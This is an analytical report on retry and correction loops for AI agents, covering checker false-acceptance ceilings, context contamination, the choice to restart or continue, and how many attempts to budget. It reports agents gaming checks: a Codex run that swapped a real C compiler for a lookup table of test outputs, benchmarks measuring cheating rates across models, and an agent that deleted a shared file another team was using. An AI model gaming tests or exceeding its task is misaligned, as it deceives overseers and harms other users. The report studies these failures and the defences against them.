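Under the two-state model with Hegde's rates, retries improve accuracy only if more than 85.9% of the flagged answers are wrong, and 87.6% were. Revising every answer would lower accuracy from 28% towards 14% if the same rates applied throughout.

A better detector would have limited benefit, because even if all 540 flagged answers had been wrong, the same repair rate would have fixed only about 66 of them. The repair rate was low because most wrong answers had no particular step to fix. In one question, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she uses seven, including three for breakfast, and sells the rest at $2 each. The model began by multiplying 16 by the three breakfast eggs and got $82 instead of $18. All its arithmetic was correct, so the only remedy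 was to start again with a better plan. Hegde estimates that at most 16% of the failures had a correct beginning followed by an identifiable arithmetic error.

### Does a failed attempt spoil the next one?

An agent that continues in the same conversation can still see its failed attempt. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes that this makes the next attempt more likely to fail, and calls the effect context contamination. In the model, the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀, and every attempt after a failure succeeds with a lower probability p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is then

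1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1).

Yang fits this to a coding agent's scores in Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*. The agent solved 76.1% of the issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. Setting p₁ to 11.3% reproduces the 81.2%.

The exact match is weak evidence, because the model has one free rate and Yang fits it to one number. Differences in difficulty between issues explain the gap just as well. The Beta model, which assumes no contamination, gives the same two percentages with α = 0.178 and β = 0.056. The two explanations' predictions for the share of issues solved within two attempts differ by less than one percentage point, or about four issues out of 500.

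Verdent describes its attempts as consecutive attempts on the same issue, but doesn't say whether the agent could see the earlier ones. Yang cites an agent called USEagent, which started afresh each time. It solved 33.2% of issues in one attempt and 49.5% within five. If every attempt had an independent 33.2% chance of success, it would have solved 86.7% within five. That gap is twice as large as Verdent's, even though USEagent carried over no context from earlier attempts. Yang attributes it to some issues being harder than others, which the independence calculation doesn't account for.

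The success formula follows from the model's assumptions, but some later proofs have an inequality backwards. One assumes that contaminated attempts are more likely to succeed than clean ones, the opposite of the model's premise. The paper's further results on how many extra attempts contamination makes necessary are therefore not safe to use.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) reports a direct test, which changed the context but kept the task the same. Six very small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, each had to choose their next tool call from four candidates. The average probability of choosing the wrong call rose from 6% to 54% when the context already included that call and its error message.

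Most of the effect came from models copying the failed call. Replacing the error message with a neutral reply still produced 83% of the increase, so the wording of the call did more harm than being told it had failed. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, while an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. The experimenters made the wrong calls by altering correct ones rather than using the models' own mistakes, which partly explains the low 6%. Much larger models may also copy less.

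When Gumaan cleared the context by deleting the failed call and let the model try again, the model repeated itself more than under any other treatment. This happened because its choices involved no randomness and it was given the same text as before. The result supports Jarmak's advice to tell the agent what failed, though ideally without the exact words of the failed action.

### Continue or start afresh

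Larger coding agents also need new information. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) took 223 software issues that an agent based on Qwen3-coder had failed to fix. They restored each run to just before the agent first changed the source code and let it continue.

| What the agent got | Issues solved, out of 223 |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 9 |
| A request to reconsider its reasoning | 13 |
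| A repair plan from its own model | 12 |
| A repair plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 |

With the same GPT-5.6 Sol plans, restarting from scratch solved 81, so keeping the agent's investigation made almost no difference to the number solved. However, restarting used 22% more tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for).

Restoring the runs from an earlier point removed their failed edits, and might have removed any contamination with them. Patel and colleagues therefore also restored runs at 90% of their length, which kept most of the failed attempt in the context. On 167 issues tested both ways, these runs solved 32.3%, compared with 34.7% for runs restored from the earlier point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A failed attempt in the context seems to do little harm if the agent also has a good plan.

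The researchers also measured damage by running the same procedure on 178 issues that the agent had already solved. The agent failed on 10 of them (5.6%) with no plan, 10 with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26 with plans from the weaker Qwen3-30B-Thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol's plans raised the repair rate from 4.0% to 35.4% without raising the damage rate.

Wang and colleagues compared restarts with and without access to the old edits. A small model monitored each run and stopped it if failure looked likely. The agent then began a new conversation, either from the original code alone or with the old edits available to inspect, apply or ignore. The monitor stopped 194 of 500 Qwen3.6-27B runs, and 80 of those 194 would have succeeded if left alone.

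| | Original code only | Old edits on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs rescued, out of 114 | 23 | 33 |
| Successful runs lost, out of 80 | 22 | 7 |
| Overall success rate (66.6% with no restarts) | 66.8% | 71.8% |

Restarting from nothing rescued 23 runs and lost 22. Keeping the edits helped mainly by losing fewer runs, since a run that was going well could continue from its existing work. Restarting added 44% to total token use, compared with 18% for keeping the edits.

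A branch of mathematics deals with when to give up on a run and start again. Suppose a program with random choices finishes in ten minutes half the time and takes ten hours the other half. Letting it run takes about five hours on average. Stopping it after ten minutes and restarting until it finishes takes 20 minutes on average. If T is the running time, a cutoff at time t gives an expected total of

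E[min(T, t)] / P(T ≤ t),

and the best cutoff minimises this. In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved that if the distribution of running times is known, no strategy beats using the same best cutoff every time. If it is unknown, the cutoffs 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible average.

The theorem assumes that a finished run is always right and that every restart has the same chance of finishing quickly. But agents often finish with a wrong patch, and some tasks, such as the five bugs for which Gemini never submitted a patch, have no quick runs. A step limit is still useful for ending runs that are making no progress.

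### Lowering the damage rate

The most effective protection is to revise only the work that the checker rejects. In the earlier example, a loop with r = 30% and d = 20% that revised all 100 patches would repair 12 of the 40 wrong ones and break 12 of the 60 right ones. If it revised only the 39 rejected patches, it would repair about 11 and break fewer than one, because only three of the 39 were right.

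Engineers often recommend small, local edits, but the evidence is mixed. In the Terraform study, rounds with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 in other rounds. That fits the advice, although harder problems may both need larger changes and cause more regressions. In the C++ study, replacing one block did more damage than rewriting the whole file. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a whole-file edit lets the model keep the program's logic consistent, whereas a change to one block may need matching changes elsewhere. Their programs were also only about 40 lines long. An edit should probably cover everything that must change together and nothing else, though this is harder to enforce than a line limit.

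Making the agent reluctant to edit isn't enough. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a pattern in Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity that was linked to judging code as buggy. When they suppressed that pattern, the model stopped editing, so it kept every correct program intact but repaired none of the wrong ones.

Regression tests, which check that existing features still work, can block changes that break something without blocking repairs. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a system that ran such tests after each round of changes to two products and paused automatically when quality measures fell. Over seven weeks it merged more than 1,094 sets of changes, and its tests detected no regressions. This is encouraging, but the same tests both blocked and counted regressions, so any they missed would be neither blocked nor counted. Roy also mentions a feature that failed completely even though it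 passed all 38 of its unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately.

If a change breaks something, the loop can go back to the last good version, as recovery blocks do. The loop saves each version with its test results. If the next version fails a test that the saved one passed, the loop discards the new version and starts again from the saved one. The set of passed tests then never shrinks, which gives the loop a measure of progress that it otherwise lacks.

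The saved version has to be complete. When Wang and colleagues copied the agent's edits at the moment the monitor raised its alarm, 18.8% of the runs stopped by mistake ended in failure. Waiting until the agent had finished its current group of edits cut this to 8.8%.

A loop that rejects every change that makes the test results worse can also get stuck. Some repairs have to break one test before they pass two others, and the loop will always reject the first half of such a repair. Letting the agent make several edits before comparing test results avoids some of these cases. If the agent keeps proposing changes that the loop discards, it needs new information, a different approach or a person.

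Rejecting revisions that fail the tests doesn't prevent damage that the tests miss. Agyekum and Santos cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which accepting only code that passed a security scanner increased hidden security damage from 12.5% to 20.8%. The correction loop can still introduce faults that the tests don't cover, and each extra round gives it another chance to do so.

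## How far does the quality of the checker limit the result?

A checker that accepts some wrong work limits how often a retry loop can succeed, no matter how many attempts it makes. With 10,000 samples per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct found a right answer to nearly every MATH problem, but a system can submit only one answer to each. Iyengar finds that the most common answer is right only about 43% of the time.

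### The ceiling

An attempt is right with probability p, and the checker accepts right work with probability t and wrong work with probability f. Suppose for now that these probabilities are the same for every attempt, that attempts are independent, and that the loop stops at the first result the checker accepts.

An attempt produces an accepted right result with probability a = tp, and an accepted wrong one with probability f(1 − p). The chance that the checker accepts it at all is therefore

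s = a + f(1 − p).

If 30% of attempts are correct (p), and the checker accepts 95% of correct attempts (t) and 10% of wrong ones (f), then 28.5% of all attempts are correct and accepted (a), and 7% are wrong but accepted. The checker therefore accepts 35.5% of attempts (s), and the other 64.5% lead to a retry.

The loop reaches attempt number i only if the checker rejected everything before it, which has probability (1 − s)^(i−1). The chance that the loop ends there with a right result is a(1 − s)^(i−1). Adding this up over attempts 1 to N gives

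(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that the checker accepts something within N attempts, and it approaches 100% as N grows. The fraction a/s is the share of accepted results that are right. It doesn't depend on N, so more attempts can never raise the loop's success rate above it. Replacing a with f(1 − p) in the same formula gives the chance that the loop accepts a wrong result.

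| Attempts allowed | Right result accepted | Wrong result accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 7.0% | 64.5% |
| 2 | 46.9% | 11.5% | 41.6% |
| 3 | 58.7% | 14.4% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 17.5% | 11.2% |
| 10 | 79.3% | 19.5% | 1.2% |
| No limit | 80.3% | 19.7% | 0% |

Going from five attempts to ten removes ten hand-offs per hundred tasks. Eight of them become right results and two become wrong acceptances.

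Iyengar proves this formula and a version for several models sharing the attempts. The formula also holds for a system that makes all N attempts and picks at random among the accepted results, so stopping at the first acceptance does not reduce accuracy. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping early saved 5% to 25% of the budget.

The ceiling is easier to see as odds. Among accepted results, the odds of right to wrong are

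p/(1 − p) × t/f.

Acceptance by this checker multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 9.5. For an agent that is right 30% of the time, the odds rise from 3:7 to about 4:1. On harder tasks, where the agent is right 5% of the time, an equally good checker raises them only from 1:19 to 1:2. Two thirds of the answers it accepts on those tasks are wrong, so the agent's success rate cannot exceed one third.

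Lowering f helps much more than raising t. Cutting f from 10% to 1% raises the first ceiling from 80% to 98% and the second from 33% to 83%. Raising t to 100% raises the first ceiling only from 80.3% to 81.1%, because rejecting a right result usually leads only to another attempt. Iyengar also shows that the success rate of a loop of N attempts is at most N × f lower than it would be with a checker that never accepts wrong work. With f at 1% and five attempts, the difference is at most five percentage points.

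### Why late acceptances deserve less trust

The tasks still in the loop after several rejections are mostly the hard ones, so a result accepted on the tenth attempt is less likely to be right than one accepted on the first. The formula treats the two as equally likely to be right because it uses the same p for every attempt.

Suppose the agent is right 55% of the time on half of the tasks and 5% of the time on the other half. The average is still 30%, so with the same checker the first attempt gives the same results as before, but later attempts give different ones. The table shows what each attempt adds per 100 tasks.

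| Attempt | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Share of acceptances that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5 | 7.0 | 20% |
| 2 | 13.3 | 5.0 | 27% |
| 3 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 37% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 47% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 55% |

The fifth attempt adds more wrong results than right ones. If a wrong acceptance does as much harm as a right one does good, the loop should stop after four attempts, even if computing is free. If the harm is four times the good, one attempt is best, and if it is eight times the good, the agent shouldn't try these tasks at all.

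Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) first made this argument about language models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They took HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and used its original tests as the checker. They then used a much larger set of tests to determine which accepted programs were right. Each model wrote 200 programs per problem. An accepted program earned one point if it was right and lost between zero and eight points if it was wrong. A problem with no accepted program scored zero.

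The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computing. When four points were deducted for each wrong answer accepted, it was five or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. Results varied more when the penalty was small. For some models, including those in the Code Llama family, the share of wrong answers accepted rose only slowly with more attempts, so many more were worthwhile.

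Stroebl and colleagues also found that some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they had. If an agent's accepted work is right 80% of the time, extra attempts can't make it as reliable as an agent that is right 85% of the time without a checker. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests, so writing better tests for those problems would have helped more than extra attempts.

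A strong model's wrong programs are more likely to pass than a weak model's. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs, but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a far weaker model. This is compatible with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If the strong model were correct 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, and the tests passed every correct program, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs would be wrong, against 12% of the weak one's. Because f depends on both the checker and the agent, an operator who changes the model has to measure it again.

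Human judges have confirmed that solutions accepted after more attempts are more often wrong. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, studied models that train on their own accepted solutions to mathematics problems. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get a solution past an automatic checker, and had experts read a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts found 28% of them wrong on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. Rao and colleagues attribute this to lucky guesses, in which broken reasoning leads to the right final answer. Two language models that judged the solutions showed the same rise, but put the error rate for five to eight attempts at 24% and 13%, so using either model instead of the experts would have understated that rate by at least half.

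An operator can notice when a checker may be accepting only wrong work by tracking its acceptance rate, even without knowing which results are right. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong attempts, and it accepts 10% of all attempts at some kind of task, that is the rate we would expect if every attempt were wrong.

### Tests that pass bad patches

A value of 10% for f may be optimistic for software tests. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review patches for issues from SWE-bench Verified. The 296 patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch without being told who or what had written it.

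The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections reflect differences of opinion rather than bad work. METR therefore divided the models' scores by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

Suppose an agent passes the tests on 70 of 100 issues, and half of those patches aren't good enough to merge. If the tests reject no good patches, they accepted 35 of the 65 bad ones, so f is 54%. The ceiling is then 50%, however many attempts the agent makes.

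The value of f depends on what counts as a right result. Some rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. An operator who only needs working code would get a lower f from the same patches. METR also notes that the agents couldn't revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would, and that better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old.

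The tests rarely rejected valid work. Maintainers reviewed 31 rejected patches, covering 27 issues, and found valid work on only one issue. But people had already screened these tests for excessive strictness. OpenAI warns that tests taken from a project's history can be too strict, because developers wrote them to confirm one specific change rather than to accept every correct solution.

### When the agent can see the tests

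The formula treats f as fixed, but an agent that can run the tests and revise its work until they pass may get better at passing them without getting better at the task.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). For each task, the agent got a written specification and a set of tests that each covered one feature. A hidden set of tests combined the same features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test might require all three in one query. The specification already called for such combinations, so a program that followed it would pass both sets.

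Nearly every agent got close to a full score on the visible tests. With Claude Code running Opus 4.6, scores on the hidden tests were 43 to 48 points lower under all three retry strategies in the study. The gap between visible and hidden scores tended to be larger on larger programs. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size accounted for only around a fifth of the variation. Extra rounds of work didn't close the gap, and it often grew in the worst cases.

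In the most extreme case, OpenAI's Codex agent was building a C compiler. Early in the run it wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table and wrote a program that looked them up. The lookup program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the version with the higher visible score, so it discarded the real compiler.

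Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it is supposed to measure. The term fits the lookup table, but such deliberate exploits were rare. More often the agent built each feature separately and the pieces didn't work together, which looks like ordinary unfinished work that the visible tests didn't detect. For this reason, one database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

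Adding tests for combinations of features cut the database gap from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap grew by 25 points, and several tasks changed little. Better tests help an agent that could do the work but didn't know it was needed. Hidden tests stay independent only while their results aren't used to trigger retries. If every hidden failure sends the agent back for another attempt, the loop also selects for programs that pass the hidden tests.

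Reading the code may catch deliberate cheating better than adding more tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents short programming problems that let them easily write the expected answers into the program or edit the test files. A model judge detected the clear cases very well, and hidden tests added little. A judge can see a table of stored answers in a short program, but it is much harder to spot missing connections between features by reading 20,000 lines of code.

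How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan, a security startup, compared 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, which gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The rates in that report range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

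Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a checker. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates also depend on the scenarios chosen. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. On CheatBench, a similar test from the Center for AI Safety, it cheated 11% of the time and every other model at least 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

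Retries make even a low rate of cheating matter. If an agent can't solve a task but cheats its way past the checker on 4.1% of attempts, it has a 57% chance of delivering a cheated result within 20 attempts. At a rate of 0.8%, the chance is 15%. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that the checker misses every cheat, so they are closer to a worst case. Still, an agent has the most chances to cheat when the task is impossible and the retry budget is large.

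### More judges, or a different check

Taking the majority vote of several model judges, instead of relying on one, makes the usual verdict on an answer more certain, even when that verdict is wrong. Voting therefore helps catch a wrong answer only if each judge is more likely to reject it than accept it. If each of nine judges independently has a 30% chance of accepting a wrong answer, the majority accepts it about 10% of the time, but if each has a 70% chance, the majority accepts it about 90% of the time.

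Right answers benefit from the same effect, so both have to go into the sum. Let T₁ and F₁ be the chances that one call to a judge accepts a right and a wrong answer, and T_k and F_k the chances that a majority of k calls does. Iyengar proves that the extra calls lower the ceiling if

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁,

that is, if voting increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones.

Iyengar tested this on stored verdicts from eight model judges, sending each call to one of the eight at random. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The rate for wrong answers rose proportionally more, so the condition holds. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

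The damage was small, however. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems but left the average almost unchanged. The success rate moved by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the extra calls were mostly a waste of money. They helped on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, because the judges' mistakes there were more scattered. Nine calls reduced wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 attempts per question.

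Judges can also miss the same fault because they all work from the same description of the task. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to speed up a data store. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it never stored anything. The test data was predictable, so the program regenerated the values on request. The requirements didn't say that the store must keep what users put into it, so another reviewer working only from those requirements and tests might well have approved the program too.

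A second check is more useful if it looks for different faults from the first. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes how the company uses agents to make routine changes across thousands of software components. Fixed checks first format the code, build it and run its tests, and return only the important error messages. The agent can call these checks at any time but doesn't know what they consist of. If they all pass, a model judge compares the change with the original instructions. The system proposes the change to the component's engineers only if every check passes.

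The judge is mainly there to catch agents that do more than they were asked, such as restructuring code or disabling an unreliable test. Tests can't detect most of this, and disabling one makes the test suite easier to pass. Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter and the agent recovered in half of those, so about one session in eight ended in a veto.

Spotify hadn't yet evaluated the judge, so nobody knows how many of the vetoes were justified, or how many bad changes got through. A recovery means the judge accepted a later version, which may still be wrong. Spotify worries most about changes that pass the tests but do the wrong thing, because reviewers have trouble spotting them among thousands of others.

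The formula shows what a second check could add. Suppose that the tests have t = 95% and f = 10%, as before, and that a judge then accepts 90% of the right patches that pass them and 40% of the wrong ones. Together they accept 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of right patches and 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of wrong ones. For an agent that is right 30% of the time, five attempts then give these results:

| | Right result accepted | Wrong result accepted | Nothing accepted |
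|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 71.3% | 17.5% | 11.2% |
| Tests, then judge | 73.3% | 8.0% | 18.8% |

The judge rejects some good patches, but further attempts make up for this. Wrong acceptances fall by more than half, and most of those avoided become hand-offs. The 40% must be the judge's error rate on wrong patches that have already passed the tests. Such patches are often plausible, so the judge's error rate on all wrong patches would probably be lower, and using it would overstate how well the tests and the judge work together.

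### How strict should the checker be?

A judge that helps when an agent has many attempts can hurt when it has few. Iyengar studied a coding agent's patches for SWE-bench Verified, using a model judge's estimate of the chance that each patch was correct. With one attempt per issue, the agent solved 32.5% of issues. Accepting only patches with an estimate above 50% reduced this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected about 23% of the correct patches and the agent had no second attempt to replace them. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one worked best with four or more.

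Iyengar's method for making such choices starts with a pilot. The operator runs the agent on some tasks with known answers, usually 32 times each, and records which results are right and which the checker accepts. A statistical model fitted to these records estimates how difficulty varies, how often different models fail the same tasks and how often repeated judge calls make the same mistake. The formula then predicts the success rate of every combination of models, attempts and checks within the budget, and the operator picks the best one.

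On tasks that weren't in the pilot, these choices scored 0.02 to 0.8 points below the best combination in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points somewhere. Always asking for nine judge calls lost 3.8 points on GPQA, for instance, and always asking for one lost 2.6. Treating errors as independent made the losses 1.2 to 4.8 times as large. The predicted success rates were often off by several points, but these prediction errors were similar for all the combinations, so the ranking was still mostly right.

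The method needs tasks with known answers, and many companies have few of these. Its score also counts a wrong acceptance and a hand-off as the same failure, so the method's recommendation for a single attempt is to use no checker, which is too lenient where wrong patches are costly. Working out how many attempts are worth paying for is a separate calculation that needs costs in money.

### Computer-checked proofs

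Retrying many times works best when the checker almost never accepts a wrong answer. One example is a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. A sound proof checker never accepts an invalid proof. It may reject a valid proof or run out of time on one, but another attempt can make up for that.

If the checker never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0), the ceiling is 100% for any task the agent has some chance of solving. Suppose the agent finds a valid proof on one attempt in a thousand (p = 0.001) and the checker accepts every valid proof. Then 1,000 attempts succeed 63% of the time and 5,000 succeed 99% of the time. If the checker also accepted one invalid proof in a thousand, about half of the proofs it accepted would be wrong. Because f has to be small compared with p, a checker that rarely makes mistakes can still be inadequate for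 tasks this difficult.

Wrong acceptances also build up when each stage of a task depends on the one before. If 80.3% of accepted results are right at each of five stages, all five are right only 33% of the time. Cutting the checker's false-acceptance rate, f, from 10% to 1% raises that 33% to 89%. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses tasks in which later stages don't reveal earlier mistakes. Without a checker, the number of model calls per stage has to grow with the logarithm of the number of stages to keep the whole task reliable, but a perfect check at each stage removes this growth.

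Engineers have proved properties of some real software in this way, including an operating system kernel called seL4. Such a proof covers only the requirements that people wrote down, though. If the requirements for a sorting program say only that the output must be in order and have the same sum as the input, the routine that turned 4, 1 into 2, 3 could be proved correct. Krentsel and colleagues distinguish this gap between the stated requirements and what people want from a gap between the assumed conditions and the real ones. For example, a proof that a storage system loses no data in a crash may assume that the disk has saved everything it reports as saved, but some disks report data as saved before they have saved it.

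## How many attempts should one task get?

The checker's mistakes limit what retries can achieve, but it is often better to stop well before reaching that limit. When to stop depends on three costs. Each attempt costs c, including computing, test runs and waiting. Handing the task to a person costs H. Accepting a wrong result costs L, which covers finding the mistake, repairing it and any harm it does in the meantime.

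### When one more attempt pays

Suppose the checker has rejected everything so far. The next attempt ends right and accepted with chance a, and wrong and accepted with chance w. Otherwise the checker rejects it too. Handing the task over now costs H. Making one more attempt first, and handing over only if it fails the check, costs on average

c + wL + (1 − a − w)H.

The attempt is worth making if this is less than H, which simplifies to

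aH > c + w(L − H).

The left side is the average saving from not needing a person. The right side is the price of the attempt plus the average extra cost of a wrong acceptance compared with a hand-off.

This rule accounts for only the next attempt. That is enough if L is larger than H and, from each attempt to the next, a only falls, w only rises and c never falls. Under these conditions, once one attempt isn't worth making, no later one is either, so planning several more would only add to the losses. Fresh attempts usually meet these conditions, because the tasks still being retried are increasingly the hard ones.

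The rule can fail if a later attempt has better odds than the next one. Suppose an attempt costs $2, a hand-off costs $60 and the checker is perfect. An agent has a 2% chance of fixing a bug, but spending $5 to reproduce it first would raise that chance to 40%. Reproducing the bug doesn't fix it, so an agent using a rule that covers only the next step would skip it. Reproducing the bug and then attempting a fix would cost $7 and save an average of $24 in hand-off costs.

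The general method for such cases is dynamic programming, which starts from the last possible step and works backwards. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies it to a small model that can pass a question to a stronger one while still writing its answer. The small model can pass the question on now, finish the answer, or write a little more and then decide with better evidence. A simple rule would compare only the first two options.

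### A budget of one, four or eight

Suppose an attempt costs $2, handing the task to a person costs $60, and accepting wrong work costs $1,000. The checker accepts all correct work, and after k failures the next attempt succeeds with probability 0.3/(1 + k), as in the earlier Beta example.

If the checker accepts 2% of wrong work, the first attempt saves an average of 0.3 × $60 = $18 in hand-offs. It costs $2, plus 0.02 × 0.7 × $940 = $13.16 for the risk of a wrong acceptance, so it is worth making by $2.84. The second attempt would save only $9 and cost $17.98. A person should therefore get the task after a single rejection. Better checkers justify more attempts:

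| Wrong work accepted | Best budget | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 attempt | $57.16 |
| 0.2% | 4 attempts | $39.77 |
| None | 8 attempts | $33.76 |

In this example, every task would cost $60 without the agent. Reducing the share of wrong work that the checker accepts from 2% to 0.2% saves about $17 per task. Making attempts free without improving the checker would save only $2 per task, and the best budget would still be one attempt.

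That depends on mistakes being expensive. If a wrong acceptance cost $250, the three budgets would be three, seven and eight attempts, so a better checker would change the budget much less. If a wrong acceptance cost more than about $1,200, the agent with the 2% checker shouldn't try these tasks at all.

Overrating the checker is expensive. An operator who believes that it accepts 0.2% of wrong work will allow four attempts. If the true figure is 2%, the average cost is $78 per task, which is worse than having no agent. Shaikh similarly concludes that accurate estimates of success matter more than a cleverer decision rule when passing questions to a stronger model.

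An operator who knows only that the checker is good could reasonably allow two attempts. In the example, two attempts achieve 91% of the possible saving with the 0.2% checker and 80% with the perfect one. With the 2% checker, they cost $63 per task, slightly more than sending every task to a person.

### Forecasting the later attempts

To apply the rule, the operator needs a value of a for attempts not yet made, and can forecast it fairly well from two rounds of data. Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FC-SWE*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to recover from failures and gave it up to eleven attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. After each failure, the agent restarted from the original code with its failed patch and the test output. It solved 41.7% of the issues on the first attempt, 52.8% within two and 70.7% within eleven. The second attempt added 11 points, and the next nine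 added an average of about two points each.

A Beta curve fitted to the first two results predicts a 73% success rate within eleven attempts, close to the measured figure. The predicted chance of success is 3.5% on the tenth attempt and 3.2% on the eleventh. If an attempt costs $2, a hand-off costs $60 and the checker is perfect, another attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 3.3%, so the best budget would be ten attempts. The checker was perfect here only because the agent retried against the same tests that determined its score.

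The pilot has to use the same kind of retry that the operator plans to use. Before this training, the model fixed 11.6% of its failures when it saw the failed patch and test output, and 13.7% when it started again from scratch. After training, it fixed 19.0% when it saw the failed patch and test output, and 17.0% when it started again.

### Later attempts cost more

The worked example charges $2 for every attempt, but an average price is usually too low for later attempts. Retries go mostly to tasks that agents fail, and those tend to use more tokens. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each SWE-bench Verified issue. Every model tended to use more tokens on the 100 issues that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2.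 *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that failed repairs used 32.5% more input tokens than successful ones with OpenAI's Codex, and 440% more with Google's Gemini CLI.

Spending more on a single attempt doesn't reliably help either. On the same issue, the most expensive of the four runs typically cost twice as much as the cheapest. Success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

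Much of an agent's cost comes from rereading the conversation so far, which its model receives again at every step. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this stored text was the largest cost in every phase of the work, even at a steep discount. If the agent continues in the same conversation after a failure, each new attempt also includes the text of all the earlier ones. If this raises the cost of the second attempt to $4, the third to $6 and so on, the best budget in the worked example with a perfect checker falls from eight attempts to two.

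Passing on only what the next step needs can avoid most of this token use. In their study of agents' costs, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each answer fed into the next problem. The model solved 67 of 70 chains when it was resent the full history, using 35,124 input tokens per chain. It solved all 70 when it was sent only the previous answer, with a check at each step, using 3,217 input tokens per chain.

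Knowing what information the next step needs is harder in a software task. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38% of the tool output from an agent's history raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent used extra turns to find the missing information again.

### Keep the current version or revise it?

An agent that revises its own work in a loop can also accept the current version instead of retrying or handing off. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) base this decision on b, the estimated chance that the current version is right. Another revision helps only if b is below r/(r + d), where r is the chance that a revision repairs a wrong version and d is the chance that it damages a right one. If the loop keeps revising, the chance of being right settles at this same threshold.

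Running the checker several times on the same piece of work gives an estimate of b. If the checker accepts correct work at rate t and incorrect work at rate f, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is correct by t/f, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f).

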